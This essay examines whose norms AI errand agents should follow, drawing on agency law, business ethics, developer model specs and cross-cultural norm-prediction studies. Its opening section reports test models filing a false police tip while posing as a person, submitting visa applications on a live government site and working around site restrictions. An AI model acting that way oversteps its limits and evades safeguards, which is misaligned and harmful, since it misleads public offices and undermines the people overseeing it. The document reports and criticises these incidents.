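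Two days later, Anthropic published its own account of this and other incidents, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It attributed most of them to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

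Persistence doesn't seem to explain the Philadelphia tip very well. As Fortune describes it, the model had a form it could complete and a task that called for completing something, but it had no information about the murder. A model that treats a form as an exercise can do harm without getting around any obstacle, and the office's staff can't see that it is an exercise.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, besides the tip, tests produced 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing its training, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The White House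 demanded incident reporting and corrective action, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026).

These were tests, but an errand agent would normally have a real user with a real need. Cutting off its access to live websites doesn't help then, because it needs them to do its job.

### What an agent owes a public office

An office first needs to know who is writing. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, describes the Philadelphia model as posing as a person. An errand agent should state, where the clerk will see it, that it is software and which user it acts for. If a form has no room for this and is meant for the applicant alone, the agent should prepare the answers and let the user submit them.

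If an agent discloses that it is an AI, a clerk who distrusts AI may put its message aside. That could leave a disabled user who depends on the agent with no way to deal with the office. But if the agent hides that it is an AI, staff can't check its authority or correct its mistakes. The user can ask the office to accept the agent as an accommodation, which also requires telling staff about the agent.

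The agent also needs authority for the specific act it performs. A user who asks for "an appointment at the consulate" has authorized a booking, but not a declaration about their income or criminal record. The agent can fill in a draft and show the user each statement that needs a signature. Local rules may also require a letter of authority or a licensed representative, for example, and the user's consent can't replace these requirements.

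Accuracy matters more here than in a restaurant booking because officials base decisions on what applicants state. Suppose a visa form asks for every foreign trip in the past five years. The agent finds four in the user's email, but a friend may have booked a fifth. The agent should ask the user whether the list is complete, and leave the answer blank until it knows. For a US visa, a deliberate false statement about something important can lead to a permanent ban. The law treats an honest mistake differently, but the user may have to convince an official that the agent made one.

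Agents also need to limit how much they send, for the same reason that they shouldn't check for appointments every five seconds. Suppose an office has 300 open applications and staff who can answer 30 enquiries a day. If each applicant asks for news every 20 days, the office gets 15 enquiries a day and can spend the rest of its time on applications. If every applicant has an agent that asks daily, the office gets 300 a day, ten times what it can answer. No application moves faster, and messages from people who write for themselves get lost among those from agents.

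An agent should therefore submit one application, put its questions in one message, and wait until the office's usual processing time has passed before asking for an update. If the website doesn't give a processing time, the agent can ask about it in that first message. Where local applicants are expected to follow up more often, the agent can do the same, but it should stop if the staff ask it to.

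## Whose norm should decide when the user, the place and the developer disagree?

An errand agent can know the local custom and still have reasons to ignore it. Suppose a user in Chicago hates haggling and wants to pay the marked price for a rug. The dealer in Istanbul expects some bargaining, the website listing the rug forbids automated offers, and the developer has trained its model to seek a discount everywhere. The agent can't satisfy all four, and each has a reasonable claim to be followed.

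### Four answers

One old answer is to follow the custom of the place. When Augustine's mother, Monica, moved to Milan in the fourth century, she found that Christians there didn't fast on Saturdays, and she was unsure whether to fast. Augustine asked the bishop, Ambrose, who replied that he fasted on Saturdays in Rome but not in Milan. He advised following the custom of whatever church you visit, to avoid giving or taking offence.

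For errands, a better reason is that people plan around local norms. An American waiter on the federal tipped minimum wage counts on tips, and a restaurant buys food for the guests who have booked. Locals also have to keep dealing with each other after a visitor leaves. But locals don't always agree, and a custom can benefit some of them and harm others, for example if the clerks at a permit office serve one ethnic group first.

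Another answer is that the user decides, because the agent works for the user. The user pays the bill, is responsible for the result and may have reasons to depart from local custom, such as a religious rule against paying interest. An agent that dropped its user's wishes whenever people elsewhere did things differently would be hard to rely on. However, users can only decide about what is theirs. The Chicago user is free to overpay for a rug, but can't decide for a restaurant that it should keep two tables empty, or for other visa applicants that they should wait longer.

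A posted rule avoids some of this trouble because it is public and applies to everyone. The agent can read it, and the user can point to it if a clerk complains. But written rules leave out much of what keeps an institution running. Employees who want to put pressure on their boss without striking sometimes "work to rule": they follow every written instruction exactly, and the work slows down badly. Institutions also write rules for their own benefit. A booking platform that bans outside agents may be protecting restaurants from no-shows or protecting its own business. The ban may also leave a disabled user with no way to book.

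The developer could instead set one standard for the whole world. If an agent never holds more than one table and always says that it is software, restaurants in Tokyo and Naples both know what to expect, and outsiders can test whether it complies. Nobody gets worse treatment because the model guessed wrong about their country. But nobody in Istanbul chose the developer, and a standard written in California will probably contain Californian customs, such as paying the marked price and getting straight to the point, which the developer may not recognize as customs.

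### What agency law settles

People have sent others to trade for them in distant markets for centuries, and courts have had to decide whose customs apply. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes the case law on agency. Under its rules, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal, the person who delegated the job, wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This includes steps the principal never mentioned but the job requires.

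The earlier *Restatement (Second)* (1958) lists the usages of the trade among the circumstances that help interpret an instruction. A principal who sends a human buyer to a market where everyone bargains has therefore probably authorized bargaining. But the buyer must still obey lawful instructions, so if the principal says to pay the asking price, market custom gives the buyer no authority to haggle.

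The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly all American states, ranks the evidence of what a contract means. Under section 1-303, the express terms come first, followed by how the parties have carried out this contract so far, their earlier dealings with each other, and finally the usage of the trade. A usage is a practice so regular in a place or trade that people are justified in expecting it. In the American timber trade, for example, a "two-by-four" measures about 1.5 by 3.5 inches. A builder in Istanbul whose agent orders some from Chicago can't return them for being too thin if the builder should have known about the usage.

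The UN convention on international sales contracts sets a stricter test for local customs. Under Article 9, a usage that the parties never discussed binds them only if they knew or ought to have known of it, and if it is widely known and regularly observed in international trade of that kind. A habit peculiar to one Istanbul market would usually fail this test. The convention also normally excludes goods for personal or household use, so it wouldn't cover the Chicago user's rug.

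In *Robinson v Mollett* (1875), a Liverpool merchant had ordered tallow through brokers in London. Following the custom of the London market, the brokers bought in bulk in their own names and divided the tallow among their customers. The merchant, who didn't know about this custom, refused to accept the tallow. The House of Lords sided with him because the custom had turned the people he hired to buy for him into sellers. An errand agent that took a commission from rug dealers because tourist guides do so would create a similar conflict of interest, and local custom would be a weak justification for it.

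These rules apply to errand agents only by analogy. The *Restatement (Third)* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, software can still form a contract for its user even if no human reviewed what it did.

It is also unclear what a user "should have known". Courts generally treat a human agent's relevant knowledge as the principal's own. If they did the same for software, they might treat the Chicago user as knowing every trade custom the model learned in training.

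Agency law offers even less to people outside the contract. A dealer can't usually sue over an insulting offer, and the next applicant for a consular slot has no contract with anyone. The law gives an agent a sensible order for interpreting its user's wishes, with explicit instructions first, then past dealings, then local usage, but it doesn't establish whether that usage is fair to everyone it affects.

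### When does a local custom deserve respect?

The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee examined the fairness of local customs in *Toward a Unified Conception of Business Ethics* (1994) and their book *Ties That Bind* (1999). In their integrative social contracts theory, they imagine people agreeing on ground rules for economic life without knowing which communities they will belong to. They argue that these people would leave each community free to make many of its own norms, because no general theory could work out in advance how to sell a rug. They call this freedom moral free space.

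A community's norm has to meet several conditions before it binds anyone:

- It must be authentic. Most members approve of following it and disapprove of breaking it, and well over half follow it in practice.
- Members must have consented to it, which requires that they can leave the community. The book adds that they must be able to speak up against the norm.
- It must not conflict with a hypernorm, a principle so basic that it applies everywhere. Agreement among religions, philosophies and international declarations is evidence of a hypernorm.

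If two norms pass and still conflict, the theory has six rules of thumb for choosing between them. A community's own norms govern dealings that stay inside it and do no serious harm to outsiders. If a community has a way of resolving conflicts with other norms, people should use it, as long as that doesn't harm outsiders. The remaining four rules favour norms that come from a larger community, that the market depends on, that fit a consistent pattern among the alternatives, or that are more precise.

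A custom passes the test of authenticity only if enough people follow it and people disapprove of those who don't. In the survey by Gössling and colleagues, only 40% of diners in Aix-en-Provence left a tip, so tipping there doesn't qualify and a visitor may leave nothing. In Malmö, 83% tipped, which is enough compliance, but the researchers didn't measure whether people there disapprove of diners who don't tip.

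The permit office that serves one ethnic group first is a harder case. If that group makes up 80% of the town, most residents might approve, and the custom would count as authentic. But nobody can get a permit elsewhere, so the residents who are served later haven't really consented. The custom also conflicts with equal treatment regardless of ethnicity, which has about as much international support as any principle. If a clerk offers to see the user early because of the user's ethnicity, the agent should decline and keep the user's ordinary place in the queue.

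An office can still serve elderly or pregnant people first, because that priority is based on need. Separate counters for men and women are harder to judge. If the waits are equal and most people of both sexes want the separation, the arrangement might fall within moral free space, but someone who considers the separation itself degrading will appeal to a hypernorm. The theory has no agreed procedure for settling that dispute.

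A customary bribe usually fails at the first step, because many people who pay bribes don't approve of them. But traders at some port might approve of paying a customs officer $50 to move a container forward. The officer would still owe the public impartial service, and traders who didn't pay would wait longer. The rule that favours local norms doesn't apply, because the payment harms others. An agent should refuse to pay even if no law forbids it, although one usually does.

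Hypernorms are the weakest part of the theory. Douglas (2000), in *Integrative Social Contracts Theory: Hype Over Hypernorms*, criticized how heavily the theory relies on them, and Donaldson and Dunfee themselves declined to write a definitive list. An AI developer that adopted the theory would have to write its own list. It would then be imposing its single standard again, this time as a set of outer limits, and the same doubts about who chose the standard would apply.

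### Approval or agreement?

Two groups of AI researchers have developed newer accounts with AI systems in mind. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) start with how people usually behave. They argue that people decide how to act by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this. The answer comes from what others encourage or punish, and it changes with the setting and over time.

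In 2025, Leibo and several of the same colleagues drew practical conclusions in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They doubt that reasonable people would all agree on one ethics if they talked long enough. They want AI systems to take account of context and keep adapting, rather than all being aligned with a single set of values. Communities could customize the systems, and many overlapping authorities would share in governing them.

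Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should do what the people affected would agree to under the right conditions. Working this out in full takes a lot of time and effort, so they propose shortcuts for routine cases. An agent might follow an established rule when one fits, and otherwise think through what everyone would accept.

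Under both accounts, the agent would bargain in the rug shop, because locals do and neither side objects. The accounts differ over the consulate's calendar. Applicants have no established way to punish software they can't see, so an agent that learns from approval and disapproval has little to learn from. A contractualist agent can work out that the other 99 applicants would never agree to let it check every five seconds. In the discriminatory queue, an agent guided only by the majority's approval would join in, but a contractualist agent would notice that the people at the back have no reason to accept the arrangement. Leibo and colleagues could reply that courts and other overlapping authorities would correct such a custom, but that correction can take years.

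A contractualist agent also has a weakness, because it usually has to imagine the agreement. If it assumes that a dealer in Istanbul reasons like an economist in Chicago, it will wrongly conclude that the dealer would agree. Evidence of what local people approve of is better for predicting what the dealer expects, though imagining an agreement is more useful for noticing who loses out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

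OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has mentioned social norms from the start, but the reason has changed. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, listed respect for social norms under the aim "Reflect well on OpenAI". In the current version, of 29 October 2026, it belongs to "care", along with attention to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This version adds a default on following relevant social norms, but people could disagree about which norms are relevant when a user in Chicago books a table in Tokyo.

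OpenAI sets the outer limits for its models. Businesses that build products on those models give instructions within these limits, and users give instructions within both. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that businesses and users can change. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values because their instructions won't cover every situation.

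Under OpenAI's new guidance on context, a preference that a model has inferred must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). So an agent that has watched its user tip 20% in Chicago for years can't use that habit to overrule a request to follow Japanese custom. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. An opening offer that might commit the user to a $1,400 rug seems to call for the same check.

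OpenAI has also given users more say over side effects, the unintended consequences of what a model does. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that controlling side effects has moved from a root-level principle, which users can't override, to a user-level one, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although according to a Claude model it made no functional difference. If a user says "hold both tables, I don't care", the agent still has to minimize harm, but a table left empty for one evening may not count as much harm.

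Another, stricter rule requires a model to treat its side effects as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. A rule like this would have been relevant to the false tip in Philadelphia, which began as an invented exercise.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). The January text distinguishes Claude's principals, the people it acts for, from everyone else it deals with. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and, where feasible, to act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept. The honesty requirement rules out inventing a rival offer when bargaining with the rug dealer,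 but the guidance doesn't settle how low an opening offer can go.

Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for Claude. The document applies to mainline, generally available models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it. A company that built an errand product on a specialized model would need to check which guidance applied.

Both companies set the final limits themselves and leave most other choices to businesses and users. They treat local norms as a factor for the model to consider. Both admit that their models don't always behave as described, so a dealer can't treat either document as a promise.

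### What do people expect of a model that acts for someone?

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used two standard economic games to test whether people judge an offer differently when a language model makes it. In the Dictator Game, one person divides £10 with another, who has no say. A sample of 1,153 people, recruited to represent the British population, rated how socially appropriate each of the 11 possible splits was, on a scale coded from −1 to 1. About half judged splits made by a person, and the rest judged splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

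Participants could earn a bonus by picking the answer that most others in their group gave. The ratings therefore show what people believe others find appropriate, which is close to the expectations in Bicchieri's definition of a norm.

Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But for eight of the 11 splits, participants rated the model's decision lower than the same decision by a person. The gap was largest when the recipient got £4 (0.21 points), and nearly as large when the recipient got half (0.20). Since nobody loses out in an equal split, some participants may have objected to leaving the decision to a model at all.

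The second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing. 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer. They found it about as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to reject it. They also didn't think a stingy offer deserved rejection more when it came from a model than when it came from a person.

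Participants thought it was more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half when a model made it than when a person did, by 0.12 to 0.17 points. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike seeing a model be unfair to the person it acts for.

The two sides in the rug sale also have a sum to divide. An agent that pays the asking price gives the dealer $700 of the $800 bargaining range, and people who think like these participants might say it had let its user down. If the agent paid $1,250, the dealer would get only $50. The comparison is loose because a real dealer doesn't know the user's limit and can make a counter-offer.

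Both samples came from rich Western countries, and the participants judged imaginary decisions. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that Borthakur and colleagues (2025) got different results when people responded to offers themselves. Those people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI system than from a person, and less likely to reject high ones. Because the results differ on which offers people hold against a machine, an agent shouldn't assume that a dealer will judge its offer as they would judge the same offer from the user.

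### A foreigner's agent

Locals may also expect different things of foreigners than of each other. They may forgive a visitor who doesn't know the custom, charge the visitor more, or both. Some museums and national parks post higher prices for foreigners. "Follow the local norm" can therefore mean doing what a local would do or what locals expect of a visitor.

Copying local people as closely as possible isn't always best. *When in Rome?* (Francis, 1991) reports an experiment in which Americans responded better to Asian negotiators who adapted moderately to American manners than to those who didn't adapt, but substantial adaptation brought no further benefit. This is one old laboratory study, and dealers in Istanbul may react differently to an American.

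Because an agent can write perfect Turkish, the dealer may take the user for a local and mistake ignorance for rudeness. If the agent says at the start that it is software acting for a customer in Chicago, the dealer can make allowances, but may also raise the price. The agent shouldn't pretend the user is local to avoid a higher price, especially where a posted rule sets a separate price for foreigners.

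The allowance probably has limits. A tourist can credibly claim not to know a custom, but that excuse is weaker for an agent that could have looked it up in seconds.

### When the agent changes the norm

One traveller who gets a custom wrong doesn't change it, but a popular agent might. In Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm because they believe that enough others do, so many agents behaving the same way could change that belief.

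Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a committed minority must be to change a group's convention. Groups of people online first settled on a shared name for a picture. The researchers then added participants who insisted on a different name, and the groups tended to switch once they made up about a quarter of the members. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that groups of language models also form naming conventions, and that a committed minority can overturn them. People give up nothing by changing a name, so a quarter may not be enough to change a norm about money.

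An agent could also mistake its own behaviour for local custom. In Bergen, 14% of diners left a tip. Suppose a third of diners there started using an agent that always tips, perhaps because it accepts whatever the payment screen suggests, and everyone else tipped as before. The share who tip would rise to about 43%, and an agent that consulted the next survey might then recommend tipping to the remaining users.

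Agents could also delay a change that people want. Sweden's offices moved towards the informal "du" after 1967 because people started writing and speaking differently. If software trained on letters from 1966 had written most of the country's correspondence, the old forms of address might have lasted much longer.

Neither the user nor the restaurant can see these effects, because each sees only one meal. The developer can count how often its agents tip in Bergen, and it could publish the figure so that researchers can separate residents' own tipping from tipping done for them by software. When the evidence about a place is weak, the developer could also have its agents ask the user instead of setting the same default everywhere.

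### The Chicago errand under each answer

We can now apply the four answers to the user's table, driver, rug and consular appointment. For the developer's column below, we assume a standard of one booking per meal, no tips unless the user asks, no haggling, and at most one calendar check per hour.

| Job | The place | The user | The posted rule | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table in Tokyo | Hold one table | Hold both until morning | Follow the restaurant's booking terms | Hold one table |
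| Driver in Tokyo | No tip | 20%, going by habit | The tip is optional | No tip |
| Rug in Istanbul | Ask about the rug, then bargain | Spend no more than $2,000 | Follow the website's terms on offers | Pay $1,900 |
| Consulate | Check as often as other applicants | Get the first free slot | One appointment per applicant | Check every hour |

The driver is the easiest case, because the user's 20% is only a habit from home and local custom points the other way.

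For the other jobs, it helps to ask who is worse off if the agent departs from local custom. If the user hates haggling and says so, the agent can pay $1,900, because the dealer will be content and the extra money is the user's own. The agent should still mention that bargaining might save a few hundred dollars. If the user has given only the budget, the agent should treat it as a limit and approach the dealer as a local buyer would, if the website allows automated offers.

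Holding both tables shifts the burden to the restaurant, so the user's wishes aren't enough to justify it. The agent should book the six o'clock table if the user usually eats at six. If the agent has a good reason to keep the later table open, it can ask the restaurant for a short hold, which isn't an imposition if the restaurant agrees.

Tipping in the United States fits this approach less well. A user who refuses to tip leaves the waiter with less money, but tipping is voluntary, and the user could refuse in person. The agent can explain what the waiter would lose and then do as the user says.

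At the consulate, an agent that checked once an hour, the most its developer allows, would give its user about an 11% chance of getting each new slot. That is twelve times the chance of any of the other 99 applicants, who each check twice a day. Following the custom at the consulate would mean checking about twice a day too. The posted limit of one appointment per applicant doesn't help, because the user only wants one. Until the consulate sets a rule for software or opens a waiting list, the agent should check about as often as a person would and tell the user that getting an appointment may take around ten days.

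## What do AI models know about local norms, and whose do they assume by default?

An errand agent can only follow a local custom that it knows or can find out. Most of a model's knowledge comes from its training text, which covers some places and some kinds of behaviour far more than others.

Early tests mostly had models judge whether behavior was acceptable. NormAd, which Rao, Yerukola and colleagues first released in 2024, does this with short stories about etiquette from 75 countries. These judgments don't show whether a model knows how much two countries differ, so later researchers asked models for numbers and compared them with surveys.

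### The 90-society test

The largest comparison uses the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which covers 150 scenarios and 90 societies. Eriksson and colleagues gave a model the name of a society and a scenario, such as arguing at a party, and asked it to estimate the average rating people there would give on the survey's scale from −2.5 to +2.5. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

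GPT-5, the first model tested, understated the differences between societies and did better on acts that people consider vulgar. The researchers publicly registered predictions that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would show the same two patterns, then tested them. Both predictions held for all three models.

A model can be wrong about how much societies differ and about which ones are stricter. Suppose researchers survey people in four invented societies about singing on a bus, and two models predict each society's average answer.

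| Society | Survey | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| D | +0.8 | +0.35 | −0.25 |

Compression is a model's tendency to estimate smaller differences between societies than surveys measure. The researchers measure it by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 would mean no compression. Both models here have a ratio of 0.5, so their estimates vary half as much across societies as the survey averages do.

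The correlation across societies measures whether a model gets the pattern of differences between them right. It is 1 for Model X, which puts the societies in the right order and the differences in the right proportion, but only 0.2 for Model Y. An agent could correct Model X's estimates by doubling each society's distance from the average. Doing the same to Model Y's estimates would make them worse, because Model Y predicts that people in B accept the singing and people in D object to it, when the opposite is true.

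The real models were much more like Model Y:

| Model | Compression ratio (c) | Correlation across societies (r) | Squared error compared with assuming no differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | 0.91 |

Suppose an agent knows the worldwide average for an act and needs to estimate how far Turkey departs from it. It could ask the model or assume that Turkey is average. The last column gives a rough estimate of the squared error from asking, as a fraction of the squared error from assuming, calculated from the other two columns as 1 + c² − 2rc. At these scores, asking Gemini 3.1 Pro would reduce the squared error by about 9%, and asking any of the others would hardly help. Because the calculation treats the average scores as one typical scenario, it will understate the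 benefit of asking for some acts and overstate it for others.

Noise in the survey explains only a little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues put the compression ratios at 0.47 to 0.54. A similar correction, which also allowed for inconsistent answers from the models, raised the correlations to between .26 and .40. Within a single society, however, the models' estimates varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much across scenarios as people's ratings did. The models exaggerated how much worse it is to shout at a funeral than to talk at a party, but missed much of the difference between countries' views of the same act.

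### Good on kissing, poor on bargaining

GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but only .12 for bargaining and .07 for talking. Largely the same behaviours were easy or hard for all four models. The models' average accuracy on each of the 15 behaviours correlated at .88 with how often people who saw a moral problem in that behaviour called it vulgar.

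Writers may spell out differences over vulgar acts more often than differences over other behaviour. A guidebook is likely to warn tourists about kissing in public, while few people write down whether people in their country mind someone reading a newspaper on a bus. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this explanation but call it provisional because they compared only 15 behaviours.

For errands, the bargaining score is the worrying one. It suggests that a model's confident remarks about where people accept bargaining are worth checking. But the survey didn't cover shops, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5 would misjudge an Istanbul rug dealer.

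The models made smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations between error and the UN's Human Development Index of −.52 to −.77. This seems to be mostly because those societies are easier to predict, rather than because the models know rich countries better. People in more developed societies tended to draw sharper distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable acts, and their norms were often closer to the worldwide pattern. When the analysis accounted for both features, most of the link with development disappeared, and for some models all of it did.

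The models also had trouble estimating how norms had changed over time. The researchers asked them to estimate ratings for the present and for 2003, then compared the differences with those between two surveys taken about twenty years apart, covering 26 societies. The models got the direction of change right in 46% to 65% of scenarios. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right 56% of the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than that, so an agent relying on one of the other models would be poor at identifying which of its assumptions about a place were out of date.

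### Asking in the local language

A model that learned Turkish customs from Turkish text might reproduce them better when asked in Turkish. Eriksson and colleagues tested this idea for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the survey's own translations. The correlations across societies rose by .04 to .12, and the models' answers captured 22% to 69% of the variation they had previously missed.

Some of the added variation did not match the real differences between societies. Claude Opus 4.6's compression ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, close to the correct value of 1, so the societies looked more different. But its correlation rose only from .24 to .29, so it became little better at telling which were stricter.

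People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries' answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. A language can point a model towards a region, but Arabic, Spanish and English are each spoken in many countries.

### When nobody names a place

The researchers also asked for ratings without mentioning any society, which shows each model's default norms. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these ratings were closest to those each model gave for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest and the United States second. Canada, New Zealand and Britain were also among the closest.

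But the models' default answers were not especially close to Americans' actual survey ratings. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how well their ratings matched each model's defaults, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The defaults therefore resemble a model's picture of the United States, which can differ from the real country. Even the Chicago user can't assume that an agent will follow their customs by default.

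Compression also makes the model's default look more neutral than it is. On average, the default was only 0.19 to 0.30 points from the mean of the model's answers for all 90 societies, partly because the model had placed those societies close together.

An agent can at least avoid this problem by always including the place in its question, but naming the country is not always enough. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) took film plots from China, India, Iran and the United States and asked GPT-4o and people from each country to write down the social norms each plot involved. Other people from the same countries judged the model's norms less specific to the culture than the human ones but about as accurate, except for a small gap in China. Telling the model to answer as someone from the country made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already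 gave the setting away. A rule such as "it is good to respect your parents" is hard to dispute anywhere, so it doesn't help an agent choose between two countries' customs.

### Better than most Americans at American norms

These results seem to conflict with the earlier findings of *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). That study used ratings of 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9. The researchers then asked models to estimate the average American rating.

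GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 participants. People could answer only in whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's answers the same way, it still beat 553 of them. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

However, participants gave their own opinions, while the models predicted an average. If five Americans rate an act 2, 4, 5, 7 and 7, the average is 5, and a model that answers 5.7 is closer to it than four of the five. One person may match the average on one act, but hardly anyone does on all 50. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison because people who rate appropriateness are partly reporting what they think their society expects. They accept that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

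*From Fallback to Frontline* argues that models can estimate a group's average opinion better than the group's own members can, partly because the models' answers vary less, and that they can do this without any experience of life in the group.

The two studies also measure different things. Most of the variation in the American ratings is between scenarios, such as fighting in church and drinking water in a park, and societies broadly agree on how those compare. The models in the 90-society test also did well at comparing scenarios within a society, where their estimates correlated with people's ratings at .83 to .87 on average. A model can therefore do very well on American norms, and fairly well on Turkish ones, even if it predicts the differences between them poorly.

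In the 90-society test, the models' estimates were off by 0.68 to 0.93 points on average, more than the typical standard deviation of 0.6 between societies. An estimate can therefore be closer to a society's average than many of its members are, and still be too inaccurate to tell two societies apart.

The models' advantage over individuals was also less dependable outside the United States. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the local average than 82% of respondents did, and the other three models came closer than 46% to 58% did. In the society where it did worst, each model outperformed between 2% and 17% of respondents.

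The models also made some strange mistakes in the American study. Participants gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, which would better fit reading a novel there. All four models overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the cinema. The models' errors tended to go in the same direction, with correlations of .29 to .60, so an agent that asks a second model to check the first may get the same wrong answer twice.

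### The taxi driver who won't take the money

Ratings of how acceptable an act is don't cover how the other person should reply. In Iran, the right reply often depends on *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and refuse things they may want. For example, a taxi driver might tell a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian passenger would recognize the courtesy and insist on paying.

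In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) built TaarofBench, a test of 450 role-play scenarios like this one. Each gives the model a place, two roles and an opening remark to answer. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. In the rest it would be out of place. For example, a boss would seem rude to refuse a traditional drink that an employee has brought for everyone. GPT-4 judged each reply against a description of what Iranians would expect, and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.

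| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| People with no Iranian background | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models tested did about as well as foreigners. They were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. All date from 2024 or earlier, and each human group had only 11 people, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

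Later models may make the same kind of mistake, because ordinary politeness doesn't prevent it. A standard classifier labelled 84.5% of Llama 3's replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations when taarof was called for. An errand agent could politely thank the driver, record the fare as zero and tell its user the ride was free, leaving the driver unpaid.

Prompting in Persian improved scores much more than prompting in local languages did in the 90-society test. DeepSeek V3's score on the scenarios that called for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models. The models may have learned the wording of polite refusals from Persian text, whereas a numerical rating has no set wording to learn. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different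 models and tasks. Still, an agent dealing with an Iranian driver has good reason to draft its reply in Persian rather than translate it from English.

### Which India?

Even when an AI agent knows the right country, it still has to determine which region's customs apply. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five Indian regions 611 questions about everyday life. They accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five respondents agreed on it, and kept the 515 questions that had an accepted answer in at least one region.

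For 132 questions, people within each of the five regions agreed on an answer, but the answer was the same in all five regions for only 52 of them (39.4%). People in the South said the most common present for new parents was bangles, while people in the East and West said clothes. When asked when shops most often offer discounts, people in the North, West and Centre said around Diwali. People in the East named Durga Puja, and people in the South added the harvest festival of Pongal.

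The researchers put the questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and named the region each time. Only 13.4% to 20.9% of the answers were fully correct, but another 61% to 75% were partly correct. In 89 of 100 sampled partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the fault was that the model had added too much. A user who wants advice can still use a long answer that includes the right custom, but an agent buying the present has to choose one custom to follow.

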